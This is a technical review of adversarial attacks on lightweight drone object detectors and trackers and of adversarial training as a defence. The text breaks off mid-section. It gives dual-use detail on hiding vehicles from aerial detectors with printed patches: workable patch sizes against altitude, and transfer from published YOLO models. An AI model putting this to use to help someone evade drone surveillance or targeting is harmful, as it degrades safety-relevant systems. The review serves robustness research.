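# Adversarial robustness of lightweight real-time object detectors on drones and edge hardware

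## How a detector runs on a drone and how it can be attacked

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Drones use detectors to find vehicles, people or faulty equipment in their video. A small drone has only a few watts to spare for computing, so it usually carries a compact detector with roughly 2 to 12 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This detector is most often from the YOLO family, named "You Only Look Once" because its models predict all their boxes in a single pass over the image.

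Adversarial robustness is how well a detector keeps working when someone alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. A detector has more parts, and an attacker can target several of them, so this section describes the parts in the order a frame passes through them.

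### From camera frame to steering command

*DUST-YOLO* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on drone video, describes the usual way a detector processes a frame. The onboard computer decodes the frame from compressed video, scales it to the network's input size (commonly 640 × 640 pixels) and normalizes the colour values. A stack of convolutional layers, the backbone, turns the pixels into grids of features, each coarser than the last. The neck then mixes the grids, combining the fine position information of the early layers with the more abstract information of the late ones. Finally, for every cell of every grid, the head computes the position and size of a possible bounding box and a score for each class.

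Most YOLO models divide the image into three grids with strides of 8, 16 and 32, so each cell covers 8, 16 or 32 pixels in each direction. For a 640 × 640 image, that makes 80 × 80 + 40 × 40 + 20 × 20 = 8,400 candidate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developers' own paper on the 2026 generation, gives the same number for the model's conventional output, with four box coordinates and one score per class at each position. With the 80 classes of the COCO benchmark, that is about 700,000 numbers per frame, nearly all of which describe background.

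The strides also explain why aerial images are hard for small models. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 16 × 16 pixel target would cover about 4 × 4 cells at stride 4, but only a few cells, or less than one, on the deeper grids. Adding a stride-4 grid to the compact detector YOLOX-Nano raised its average precision on small objects in the drone dataset VisDrone by 31% relative to the original. The extra grid takes more computation and memory, and standard nano models don't have it. In those models, *SDD-YOLO* (Chen, Sa and colleagues, 2026) notes, an 8-pixel target shrinks to a single cell. A detection that depends on one to four cells has little redundancy, so it seems reasonable to expect that such a target is easier to hide by attack, though this doesn't strictly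 follow.

Several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same object, so the raw output contains clusters of overlapping boxes. To remove the duplicates, non-maximum suppression (NMS) drops every candidate below a confidence threshold, keeps the highest-scoring box of a class, deletes the other boxes of that class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the best box still left. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The network does the same arithmetic for every frame, but the amount of work in NMS depends on how many candidates clear the threshold, which an attacker can influence. YOLO26 can avoid NMS by using a second head that learns to give one box per object and outputs at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues report that this lowers average precision by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

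The remaining boxes go to a tracker, a program that links boxes from successive frames into one path per object. They then go to the autopilot, which can convert the offset between the box and the image centre into a steering command. Lei and colleagues stress that such systems depend on reliable boxes. However, a tracker can usually carry a path through a few frames without a detection, so an attack that works in one frame out of ten may not change the drone's course.

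### Accuracy and the frame budget

For the measure AP50, a predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct; recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A lower confidence threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve:

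AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. The mean over all classes is mAP50. A stricter figure, mAP50–95, averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and comes out lower. Usage varies: Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reserve "mAP" for the average over thresholds, so two papers can print the same abbreviation and mean different things. Clean accuracy is a detector's AP on unaltered images, and robust accuracy its AP on images that a stated attack has altered.

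The 0.5 limit allows a larger error in pixels for large objects than for small ones. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of exactly 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. That shift is 30 pixels for a truck 90 pixels wide, but only 5 pixels for a person 15 pixels wide.

Latency is the time from the arrival of a frame to its result, and throughput is the number of frames processed per second (FPS). If the computer handles one frame at a time, throughput is 1,000 divided by the latency in milliseconds. If it overlaps the processing stages of successive frames, throughput can rise while latency stays the same. The frame budget is the time available per frame. At 30 FPS it is 33.3 ms, during which a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers half a metre. Some tasks need fewer frames, and Nguyen and colleagues cite minimums of 10 FPS for traffic and 2 to 3 FPS for people walking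 through an area.

Published latencies often include only the time spent running the network, which Lin and colleagues call a common pitfall in drone research. The full processing time can be much longer. In *Does YOLO26 Truly Offer Advantages Over Its Predecessors for Edge Deployment?*, Ranjan, Kothawade and colleagues (2026) timed detectors of live and dead fish on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The network in YOLOv8n, the nano model of the 2023 generation, took 0.86 ms and its post-processing took 1.8 ms, but the whole process, from loading an image to producing the final boxes, took 9.2 ms. YOLO26n cut post-processing to 0.18 ms but took 11.2 ms in total because other overheads grew.

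### Measured speeds on edge boards

*A Performance Analysis of You Only Look Once Models* (Rey, Bernardos and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful measurements for drones. Rey and colleagues trained YOLOv8n and the next size up, YOLOv8s, which have 3.0 and 11.1 million parameters according to Ranjan and colleagues. They used two NVIDIA Jetson boards with GPUs, the Orin Nano and the more powerful Orin NX, and a Raspberry Pi 5, which had to run the network on its CPU. FP32 and FP16 are 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point formats. INT8 is an 8-bit integer format, to which Rey and colleagues converted the trained models (post-training quantization).

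| Board | Model | Precision | FPS, network only | mAP50 | Mean power (W) | Energy per frame (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8n | FP32 | 37.0 | 0.962 | 8.3 | 0.245 |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8n | FP16 | 40.0 | 0.962 | 7.4 | 0.208 |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8n | INT8 | 44.9 | 0.827 | 7.5 | 0.185 |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8s | FP32 | 27.0 | 0.977 | 8.8 | 0.379 |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv8s | FP16 | 37.9 | 0.977 | 7.8 | 0.302 |
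| Orin Nano | YOLOv8s | INT8 | 41.2 | 0.919 | 7.3 | 0.223 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8n | FP32 | 52.2 | 0.962 | 12.5 | 0.235 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8n | FP16 | 58.8 | 0.962 | 10.9 | 0.203 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8n | INT8 | 65.8 | 0.828 | 10.3 | 0.179 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8s | FP32 | 35.7 | 0.978 | 14.2 | 0.399 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8s | FP16 | 48.2 | 0.978 | 12.8 | 0.279 |
| Orin NX | YOLOv8s | INT8 | 56.3 | 0.920 | 11.0 | 0.233 |
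| Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLOv8n | FP32 | 8.5 | 0.961 | 5.4 | 0.738 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | YOLOv8s | FP32 | 7.3 | 0.962 | 5.4 | 1.498 |

Rey and colleagues label the power column in watt-seconds, but their energy per frame is consistent with those figures only if the column is in watts. Their 7.3 FPS for YOLOv8s on the Raspberry Pi conflicts with the 211 ms per image that they report elsewhere, which would be 4.7 FPS. The board processed 217 images in a minute, which also points to the lower speed.

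The accuracy figures are high because the detector had to find only one kind of object, a small wheeled robot, in 6,000 images that drones took inside one room. On VisDrone, which has crowded streets and tiny targets, Lin and colleagues report an mAP50 of 43.7% for a pruned version of a much larger detector, running on an Orin NX at 36.3 ms end to end. The relative differences in the table are probably more informative than the absolute values. FP16 does not reduce accuracy. INT8 lowers the nano model's mAP50 by 13 points and, on the Orin Nano, runs 5 FPS faster than FP16. The Raspberry Pi draws the least power but is so slow that it uses at least three times as much energy per frame as either Jetson in FP32.

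Rey and colleagues also ran the Jetson boards in a working drone system, where a ground station received the video and passed it to the board, leaving less time to spare. On the Orin Nano, the round trip took between 44 and 73 ms, depending on the model and precision. On the Orin NX, only YOLOv8n in INT8 met the 33.3 ms budget, at 30.0 ms, and it was the least accurate configuration on that board. Wiring the camera straight to the computer would save part of the overhead, but running at 30 FPS on this hardware would still leave very little time for a defence.

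Jocher and colleagues report that the nano model of YOLO26 (YOLO26n) has 2.4 million parameters and needs 5.4 billion arithmetic operations per frame, while the small model (YOLO26s) has 9.5 million parameters and needs 20.7 billion operations. The previous generation's nano model, YOLO11n, needs 6.5 billion. On COCO, YOLO26n reaches an mAP50–95 of 40.9 and YOLO26s reaches 48.6. The developers timed YOLO26n at 1.7 ms on a T4 data-centre GPU and 38.9 ms on a Xeon server processor, neither of which a small drone carries. Ranjan and colleagues independently measured it at 7.51 FPS on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small board. That is no better than the 8.5 FPS of the older YOLOv8n in the table, but the comparison is loose because the two measurements used different runtime software. Ranjan and colleagues also found that without a fan the board passed 80 °C and slowed down within minutes.

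### Why recognition happens on board

A drone could send its video to a large computer that runs a bigger and perhaps more robust model and sends back the boxes, but the radio link adds delay and can fail. When Rey and colleagues tested YOLOv8s both ways, a cloud server in London processed a frame from Madrid in 6.8 ms, against 32.6 ms on the Jetson board, but communication added 341 ms, and the total varied by about 70 ms from frame to frame. At 15 metres per second, a drone moves five metres before the answer arrives. A different protocol and a nearer server would shorten the delay, but neither helps where there is no link. Rey and colleagues list remote pipelines, emergency response and defence operations among the cases in which a drone can't count on a link, and in war an opponent may jam it. A detector on board keeps working without the link, but it has to be small enough to run on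 the drone's hardware.

### What an attacker can aim for

Nguyen and colleagues sort attacks on detectors by the outcome the attacker wants. A vanishing attack hides an object by pushing the confidence of every candidate box on it below the threshold. Some detectors have a separate "objectness" score, but the conventional YOLO26 output has only class scores, so the attack must lower those. A fabrication attack raises scores where there is no object. A miscategorization attack leaves the box in place and changes its label. A latency attack fills the image with phantom candidates so that NMS has more boxes to sort and compare. The detections may stay correct but arrive late. Some attacks don't target a specific outcome and just maximize the detector's error.

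Attacks fall into two groups. A bounded attack can change every pixel, but none by more than a perturbation budget ε, which researchers state in steps of 1/255. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change a person will hardly notice. An adversarial patch can use any colours but must stay inside a limited area, and anyone can see it. A patch can sometimes work without covering the object, because each cell of a detector's grid draws on a region of the image much wider than itself. Nguyen and colleagues cite work that found one-stage detectors, such as YOLO, easier to attack than two-stage ones, such as Faster R-CNN, partly because the cells of one-stage detectors draw on wider regions. That comparison involved YOLOv4 and models of its age, which are far larger than a nano model.

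Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the network's structure and weights and can compute gradients. Of the white-box attacks in the survey, two needed 50 to 100 queries and another needed more than 600. In a transfer attack, they compute the perturbation on a substitute model, or on several at once using a weighted sum of their losses, and hope it also works on the target. Transfer attacks tend to be less effective the more the substitute differs from the target. In a query attack, they submit images to the target and use the returned boxes and scores to adjust the perturbation. A defence also has to contend with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows both the model and the defence.

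### Projected gradient descent

The standard bounded attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the clean image, or from a random point close to it, and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₖ, y; θ) ) )

Here xₖ is the image after k steps, y the list of true boxes and labels, and θ the detector's weights, which stay fixed. L is the loss, the error that training minimizes. In a detector, it adds up errors in the class scores, the box positions and, where the model has one, the objectness score. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value of each pixel would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1 or −1), so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then clips each value to within ε of the original image and to the valid colour range.

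For example, with ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value that starts at 120 (all in units of 1/255) reaches 128 after four updates if the gradient keeps pointing upwards. A fifth update would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. Each update requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The update as written pushes the detector toward errors without aiming for a specific one. To hide objects, an attacker replaces L with a loss that grows as the confidence scores fall. To change a label, the attacker replaces the true label with the false one and steps against the gradient instead of along it. If ten steps of PGD fail to break a detector, fifty steps or a better loss may still succeed, so a robust accuracy means little unless the paper also states ε, the number of steps and the loss.

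### What a person on the ground could use

PGD on the whole frame requires access to the pixels after the camera has recorded them. To get that access, someone on the ground would have to break into the drone's software or, if the drone sends video to another computer, into the connection. Researchers still use bounded attacks such as PGD because they are a convenient stress test and provide the attacked images needed for adversarial training. But a low score under PGD does not show that a passer-by could defeat the drone's detector.

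Query attacks are unrealistic for a similar reason, since a passing drone does not report its confidence scores to people on the ground. Transfer attacks are the plausible option. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, publishes its models, and if a drone maker trains one of them further on aerial images, an attacker can use the published version as a fair substitute. A captured drone might supply the actual model file, which would make a white-box attack possible. In either case the attacker can do the computing days in advance, so it hardly matters that some attacks in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues take minutes per image.

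That leaves the patch, as a print on a tarpaulin, a roof or clothing. It has to work from angles and in light that its maker can't choose. The common remedy is expectation over transformation, which minimizes the attacker's loss on average over many simulated views:

δ* = arg min over δ of E_{t∼T} [ L_adv( t(x + δ), y; θ ) ]

where δ is the pattern, t a random change of angle, size or lighting from a set T, and L_adv a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. Further terms penalize colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur.

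Distance may be the harder limit. A camera that looks straight down from 50 metres with an 80-degree field of view covers about 84 metres of ground, so each pixel spans about 13 centimetres when the image is scaled to 640 pixels across. A car is about 34 pixels long, and a patch one metre square covers fewer than 8 × 8 pixels, about one cell at stride 8. From 100 metres, the patch covers about 4 × 4 pixels. Little of a printed pattern survives at that size, so the attacker needs a very large patch or a drone that comes close, as it will when following a target. The patch must also keep fooling the detector for enough consecutive frames that the tracker loses the object.

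Hiding or mislabelling one's own vehicle is the most realistic aim under these conditions, though a plain tarpaulin or net is an alternative to the patch for hiding it. Fabrication is possible in principle, but a dummy vehicle has the same effect and requires no knowledge of the network. A latency attack from the ground looks hardest because the attacker needs many phantom boxes, and the latency attack in the survey produces them by digitally perturbing the entire image.

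## Attacks demonstrated on drone vision

Hiding a vehicle with a patch is the most plausible attack from the ground, though most of the evidence for it comes from stored images rather than flights. Six research groups tested parts of the problem between 2021 and 2025, but none flew a compact, compressed detector over a printed patch. They attacked older detectors, from YOLOv3 to YOLOv8, so the exact figures may not hold for YOLO26.

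### Patterns pasted into aerial photographs

In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to measure how altitude affects an adversarial patch. They photographed traffic in California and Ohio from 50, 70 and 90 metres, with the camera pointing almost straight down, and labelled 90,886 vehicles in 6,284 images. They trained YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN (a two-stage detector) and DETR (a transformer-based detector) on half of the images. They then pasted a square patch onto the roof of every vehicle. In images 1,920 pixels wide, the patch was 50 pixels across at 50 metres, 40 at 70 metres and 30 at 90 metres. A single printed patch would shrink from 50 pixels to 36 and then 28, so these sizes slightly favour the attacker at the higher altitudes.

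The table gives the mAP50 of YOLOv8.

| Pattern on the roofs | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Random noise | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.980 |
| Patch made for YOLOv8 (50, 40, 30 pixels) | 0.337 | 0.100 | 0.745 |
| Same patch, smaller (40, 30, 20 pixels) | 0.347 | 0.399 | 0.986 |
| Same patch, smallest (30, 20, 10 pixels) | 0.842 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Patch made for Faster R-CNN | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.976 |
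| Patch made without any detector | 0.940 | 0.830 | 0.972 |

The results are easier to understand by patch size than by altitude. Patches of 40 or 50 pixels lowered mAP50 to between 0.10 and 0.35. Patches of 30 pixels left it between 0.40 and 0.84, and patches of 20 pixels or fewer had almost no effect. YOLOv8 normally scales its input to 640 pixels, which shrinks a 20-pixel patch to less than 7 pixels wide, too small to fill one cell at stride 8.

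With the 80-degree camera from the earlier example, a 50-pixel patch seen from 50 metres would be about 2.2 metres wide, which is wider than most cars. A one-metre patch would be 23 pixels wide, close to the size that had no effect.

The last two rows of the table apply to an attacker who doesn't have the drone's model. The patch made for Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv8's score by less than 5 points. Two other patches were made with CLIP, a general image model, instead of a detector, and the better one lowered the score by at most 16 points. The YOLOv8 patch transferred well to DETR. It lowered DETR's mAP50 at 50 metres to 0.313, while the patch made for DETR itself only lowered it to 0.507. An attacker who starts from a published YOLO model would have a closer substitute for the drone's model than Faster R-CNN, so the small losses in the table probably understate what such an attacker could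 do.

Any object on a roof covers part of the car, so a test needs a control to separate that effect from the effect of the pattern. For YOLOv8, random noise lowered the score by only 1 to 3 points. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Kong, Liang and Ren, 2024) reported a much larger drop after covering 30% of each vehicle's area in another drone dataset, DroneVehicle. It tested four versions of YOLOv5, setting each one's mAP50–95 on clean images to 100. A random pattern lowered the score to between 11 and 26, and patches made for each detector lowered it to between 4 and 12, so covering the vehicle accounted for most of the drop.

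The training data is a likely reason for the difference. Sun and colleagues trained their detectors on images from the same collection as the test images, whereas Kong and colleagues used detectors trained on other datasets. The stricter accuracy measure may also have contributed. A drone over unfamiliar terrain is closer to the conditions Kong and colleagues tested, where a sheet of random colours would work almost as well for an attacker as a carefully computed patch.

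In *URAdv*, Xi, Ru and colleagues (2025) tried to make a patch that keeps working in bad weather and with poor cameras. Their dataset, VisDrone-13, consists of VisDrone images. Of these, 10% are unaltered, and the rest have simulated rain, snow, fog or frost, one of four kinds of blur, or one of four kinds of sensor noise. They mainly attacked the small YOLOv5, which has about 7 million parameters. It missed or mislabelled 82% of the objects that carried the patch, compared with 32% with random cover, and much of the effect carried over to the large YOLOv5. When they varied the simulated light and shadow, the attack's success rate stayed above 75%.

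However, Xi and colleagues appear to paste the patch into images that already contain the weather or blur. They vary the patch's brightness, noise and angle, but don't mention blurring it. A moving camera would blur a real patch along with the car, so the sharp pasted patch is easier for the network to pick up. The 82% is therefore probably too high for real flights in poor conditions.

### Printed patches filmed from above

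In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first tests with printed patches and real cars. They filmed a car park from a drone 60 metres up and a street from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up. One patch was a sheet on the car's roof, measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. Another was a set of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. They attacked YOLOv3, which is far larger than a compact detector, and ran it afterwards on the recorded video.

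The reported ratio is the car's average objectness score with the patch divided by its average score without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the average score by three quarters.

| Place and patch | Conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, roof patch | Parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Street, roof patch | Parked, shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Street, roof patch | Moving, sun and shade | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
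| Street, ground strips | Parked, sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, roof patch | Parked, sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, roof patch | Parked, shade | – | – | 0.208 |

The losses range from 25% to 80%, though Du and colleagues give 25% to 85% in their text. A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. In their photographs, the scores of three cars fell from above 0.9 to between 0.29 and 0.40. The detector misses all three at their threshold of 0.5 but would still detect them at 0.25. A car that loses 25% of a score of 0.9 would still be detected at either threshold.

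Printing also made the patches much weaker. In simulation, the roof patch for the car park lowered the score by 88%, but the printed version lowered it by 49% and 25% on the two cars parked in the sun. The ground strips did better than the roof patch in simulation but worse in print, perhaps because a 20-centimetre strip is less than two pixels wide when each pixel spans 13 centimetres.

Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison. In their simulations, a random pattern removed 29% of the score on the street and 51% in the car park, so cover alone could account for the weaker results. They also made the patches with several hundred images of the same street and car park, which is an unusual advantage because someone trying to hide a moving vehicle can't film every place in advance.

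Kong and colleagues ran a smaller physical test with model cars, putting patches two centimetres wide on the roofs and photographing them from a distance that simulated an altitude of 30 to 60 metres. On grass, a patch in the colours of the surroundings lowered the detector's score to 27.4, and a conspicuous patch from earlier work lowered it to 30.8. The conspicuous patch had been stronger in the digital tests. A gap of three points in one set of photographs isn't enough to show which patch is better, and a scale model reproduces the number of pixels on the car but not haze, vibration or the movement of a drone.

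### An attack on the tracker's input

Some drones follow a target with a Siamese tracker instead of running a detector on every frame. The tracker is a network that compares a stored picture of the target with a search region cropped around the target's last known position and picks the best match. *Ad2Attack* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2022) attacked seven such trackers with a second network that redraws the search region before the tracker receives it. A person would hardly notice the changes.

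On average over three drone benchmarks, the attack lowered the trackers' precision (how often the predicted centre lies close to the true one) from 0.72–0.80 to 0.31–0.53. The redrawing begins by shrinking the image, which loses detail, so Fu and colleagues checked whether that alone lowered the precision of the tracker SiamAPN. On one benchmark, shrinking and re-enlarging the image lowered it from 0.710 to 0.694, while the full attack lowered it to 0.422. They had trained the attack against only one of the seven trackers, SiamRPN++. The other six lost more precision than it did, so an attacker would not need the exact model, at least for these trackers.

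Fu and colleagues also ran the attack against SiamAPN on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a more powerful board than the Orin Nano. In three real-world sequences, the tracker soon drifted off its target and lost it. The attack ran at 72 frames per second, or about 14 ms per frame, which would take up less than half of the 33 ms available per frame at 30 FPS. They report the predicted boxes, but not the flight path of a drone steering by them.

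The attack has to run on the drone, and an intruder with that much access could change the bounding boxes or steering commands directly. The attack is therefore a stress test, like PGD on the whole frame.

### One multirotor in front of another

Hanfeld and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacked network steers a real aircraft. They targeted PULP-Frontnet, a network for the Crazyflie, a very small multirotor. PULP-Frontnet estimates a person's position and orientation from a greyscale image of 160 × 96 pixels, so it is not an object detector. The controller uses these estimates to move the drone and keep the person in the centre of the view. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues first worked with 4,028 stored images and found that a patch carried by a second multirotor could shift the estimated position towards a place the attacker had chosen.

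Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, then tested the attack in flight. The victim multirotor ran a quantized version of the network. Patches made for the full-precision version also worked on the quantized one, though less well. The attacking multirotor carried two printed patches, one on each side, and turned to show one or the other. The attacker was supposed to pull the victim along a smooth path that stayed within half a metre to either side.

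The victim was on average 0.57 metres from that path with only a person in the room, 0.47 metres with only the attacker, and 0.34 metres with both. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that in the second half of the test with both, the person drew the victim away from the attacker and happened to walk in a way that reduced the error. The first two tests therefore give a cleaner comparison, and the difference between them is less than half the standard deviation of about 0.25 metres.

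None of the three tests used a blank or random board. PULP-Frontnet always outputs a position, even when no person is in the image, so it might have followed any large object in front of the camera. The flights show that the attacker could distract the victim from a person, but not yet the full control that Hanfeld and colleagues aim for.

The attacker must also know the network's weights and the victim's position, and must keep a second aircraft in the victim's view. The patches caused so much drag that the attacker could only fly slowly. In the simulations, the estimate was harder to shift to places where people rarely stood in the training images.

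The victims in the six groups' experiments differ in how close they come to the compressed networks that drones carry:

| Study | Victim | Kind of test | Compressed | Ran on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Printed patches, 40 and 60 m | Not reported | No |
| Sun and colleagues | YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, DETR | Pasted patches, 50 to 90 m | Not reported | No |
| Kong and colleagues | Four versions of YOLOv5 | Pasted patches; model cars | Not reported | No |
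| Xi and colleagues | Small and large YOLOv5 | Pasted patches | Not reported | No |
| Fu and colleagues | Seven Siamese trackers | Altered video | Not reported | One tracker, on a Jetson board |
| Hanfeld and colleagues | PULP-Frontnet | Flight | Yes, quantized | Yes |

### What weakens a patch in flight

A patch covers only part of its target and depends on fine detail, while a detector can often recognize a car from its outline. The patch therefore tends to fail before the detector does as a drone climbs. In the images of Sun and colleagues, the patch had lost most of its effect at 90 metres, but YOLOv8 still found almost every unpatched car. At higher altitudes, the detector begins to miss even unpatched cars. There should be a range of altitudes in between where the patch fails but the detector still works, though this range may be narrower for a nano model without a stride-4 grid.

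A change of viewing angle has a similar effect. When the camera looks 60 degrees from the vertical, a flat roof appears half as deep, and a patch that covers 8 × 8 pixels from directly overhead covers 8 × 4. The side of the car also comes into view, giving the detector something else to recognize. Sun and colleagues note that existing drone datasets consist mostly of side views with blurred roofs, so detectors trained on them should do well on the slanted views in which a roof patch is weakest. A detector trained only on overhead images may do worse at such angles.

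Motion blur depends more on rotation than on speed. At 15 metres per second and an exposure of 1/100 second, the drone moves 15 centimetres, which shifts the image by about one pixel in the earlier example. If the camera turns at 50 degrees per second, the image shifts by four pixels during the same exposure. That is half the width of an 8-pixel patch but only about an eighth of the length of a car. Blur also weakens the car's edges and can lower the detector's confidence, so a weakened patch may still work. A stabilized camera mount removes much of the rotation, which makes both the detector and the patch more effective.

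The evidence on lighting is mixed. In Du and colleagues' street tests, the patch worked equally well on the grey car in sun and shade, but better on the white car in shade. Bright sun can wash out a pattern's colours, while shade reduces the contrast of the whole scene. Simulated weather lowered the detector's scores even without a patch. It also made the roof patches less effective, reducing the share of the score they removed from 71% to 62% on the street and from 88% to 77% in the car park.

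Preparing a patch for bad weather didn't help in those simulations. The patches Du and colleagues made with simulated weather removed only 56% and 69% under the same conditions. Xi and colleagues used a wider range of disturbances and reported a high success rate, but they compared their patch with random cover, not with a patch made from undisturbed images. So it is unclear whether the disturbances in VisDrone-13 made the patch stronger.

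Finally, the detector has another chance to detect the object in every frame. If a patch hid a car in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent, the car would stay hidden for ten frames in a row about 35% of the time, and for thirty frames, or one second of video, about 4% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because the angle, light and distance barely change from one to the next. Misses therefore come in runs, which can last long enough for the tracker to drop the car. The detector's ordinary misses add to those runs. With a Siamese tracker, consecutive frames can even help the attacker, because each search region depends on the previous box, so an error in one frame moves the region for the next.

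## Adversarial training of one-stage detectors

Adversarial training is the most thoroughly tested way to make a detector resist attacks. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and adjusts the weights so that it still finds the objects. Only the weights change, so the finished detector runs at the same speed as one trained normally. Most of the evidence comes from detectors far too large to run on a small drone.

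### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on clean images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the worst images an attacker could make within the perturbation budget:

θ* = arg min over θ of E_{(x,y)} [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its true boxes and labels, and δ is the perturbation. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any colour value. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so developers approximate it with one or a few steps of PGD. If the approximation is poor, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

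Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, describe the procedure for YOLOv4, a one-stage detector whose loss has three terms:

L = L_obj + L_box + L_cls

The objectness term L_obj depends on the score C, the network's confidence that a box contains an object. It is −ln C for a box with an object and −ln(1 − C) for a box without one, with a smaller weight on the empty boxes. An attack that lowers the score of a real car from 0.9 to 0.3 raises the car's term from 0.11 to 1.20. The box term L_box is 1 − IoU plus penalties for the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes and for their difference in shape. The class term L_cls has the same logarithmic form as L_obj, summed over all classes.

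One training step then runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, run the detector and compute the three terms separately.
2. For each term, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels and move every colour value by ε in the direction that increases that term. This gives three attacked copies of each image.
3. Run the detector on the three copies and keep the one with the highest total loss.
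4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the total loss on the clean image and on that copy.

Choi and Tian trained with single-step attacks from a random starting point, using ε = 4/255. They considered this as effective as training with PGD while requiring much less computation. Single-step training can still fail through catastrophic overfitting, where the model resists the single-step attack but remains defenceless against attacks with several steps. Choi and Tian tested the trained detectors with ten-step PGD, which would expose such a failure.

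### Which term to attack

The gradients of the class, box and objectness losses can point in different directions, so an image altered to spoil the class scores may leave the boxes intact. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose which loss to attack. Multi-task domain training (MTD, 2019) compares the class and box losses and attacks the larger one. Class-aware training (CWAT, 2021) attacks both but weights them by how many objects of each class the image contains, so that twenty cars do not outweigh one cyclist. Neither method uses the objectness loss, which Choi and Tian considered the weak point of YOLO detectors.

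Their attacks on an ordinary YOLOv4 support this. On the driving dataset KITTI, its clean mAP50 was 80.1 out of 100. Ten-step PGD with ε = 4 lowered it by 4.1 points when it attacked the box term of the loss, 2.6 points with the class term and 51.7 points with the objectness term. Attacking the total loss lowered it by 51.5 points, so an attacker gains almost nothing by targeting objectness alone.

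The next table gives the mAP50 of each trained model under the objectness attack, on KITTI and on a COCO subset with eight traffic classes.

| Term attacked during training | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Box | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Class | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Larger of class and box (MTD) | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Total loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
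| Strongest of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, training against the objectness attack alone beats every other training method by at least 7 points. On COCO traffic, all the adversarially trained models are within about 3 points of each other, and the full procedure beats plain training on the total loss by 0.2 points. Choi and Tian suspect that the gradients of the class and box terms conflict more on KITTI. The KITTI result may also be less stable because the training set had only about 3,700 images, compared with 71,536 for COCO traffic. They do not report the trained models' mAP50 on clean images, so the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy is unknown.

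The attack may also have been mild. An ordinary YOLOv4 kept 28 points at ε = 4 and 24 at ε = 8, whereas other ordinary detectors fall almost to zero. This is probably because nearly all of a detector's candidate boxes are empty, so raising the objectness loss mainly creates false detections, and Choi and Tian's example images show many of them. False detections lower precision but leave the true boxes in place. An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle has to lower the scores of real objects, so training against that attack would be closer to the threat a drone faces.

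### A re-test with smaller steps

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, checked whether earlier defences worked. They trained on 16,551 images from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and tested on 4,952. They used two detectors, neither of which is compact. One was SSD, an early one-stage model with an input of 300 × 300 pixels, and the other was the two-stage Faster R-CNN, with an input of 1000 × 600.

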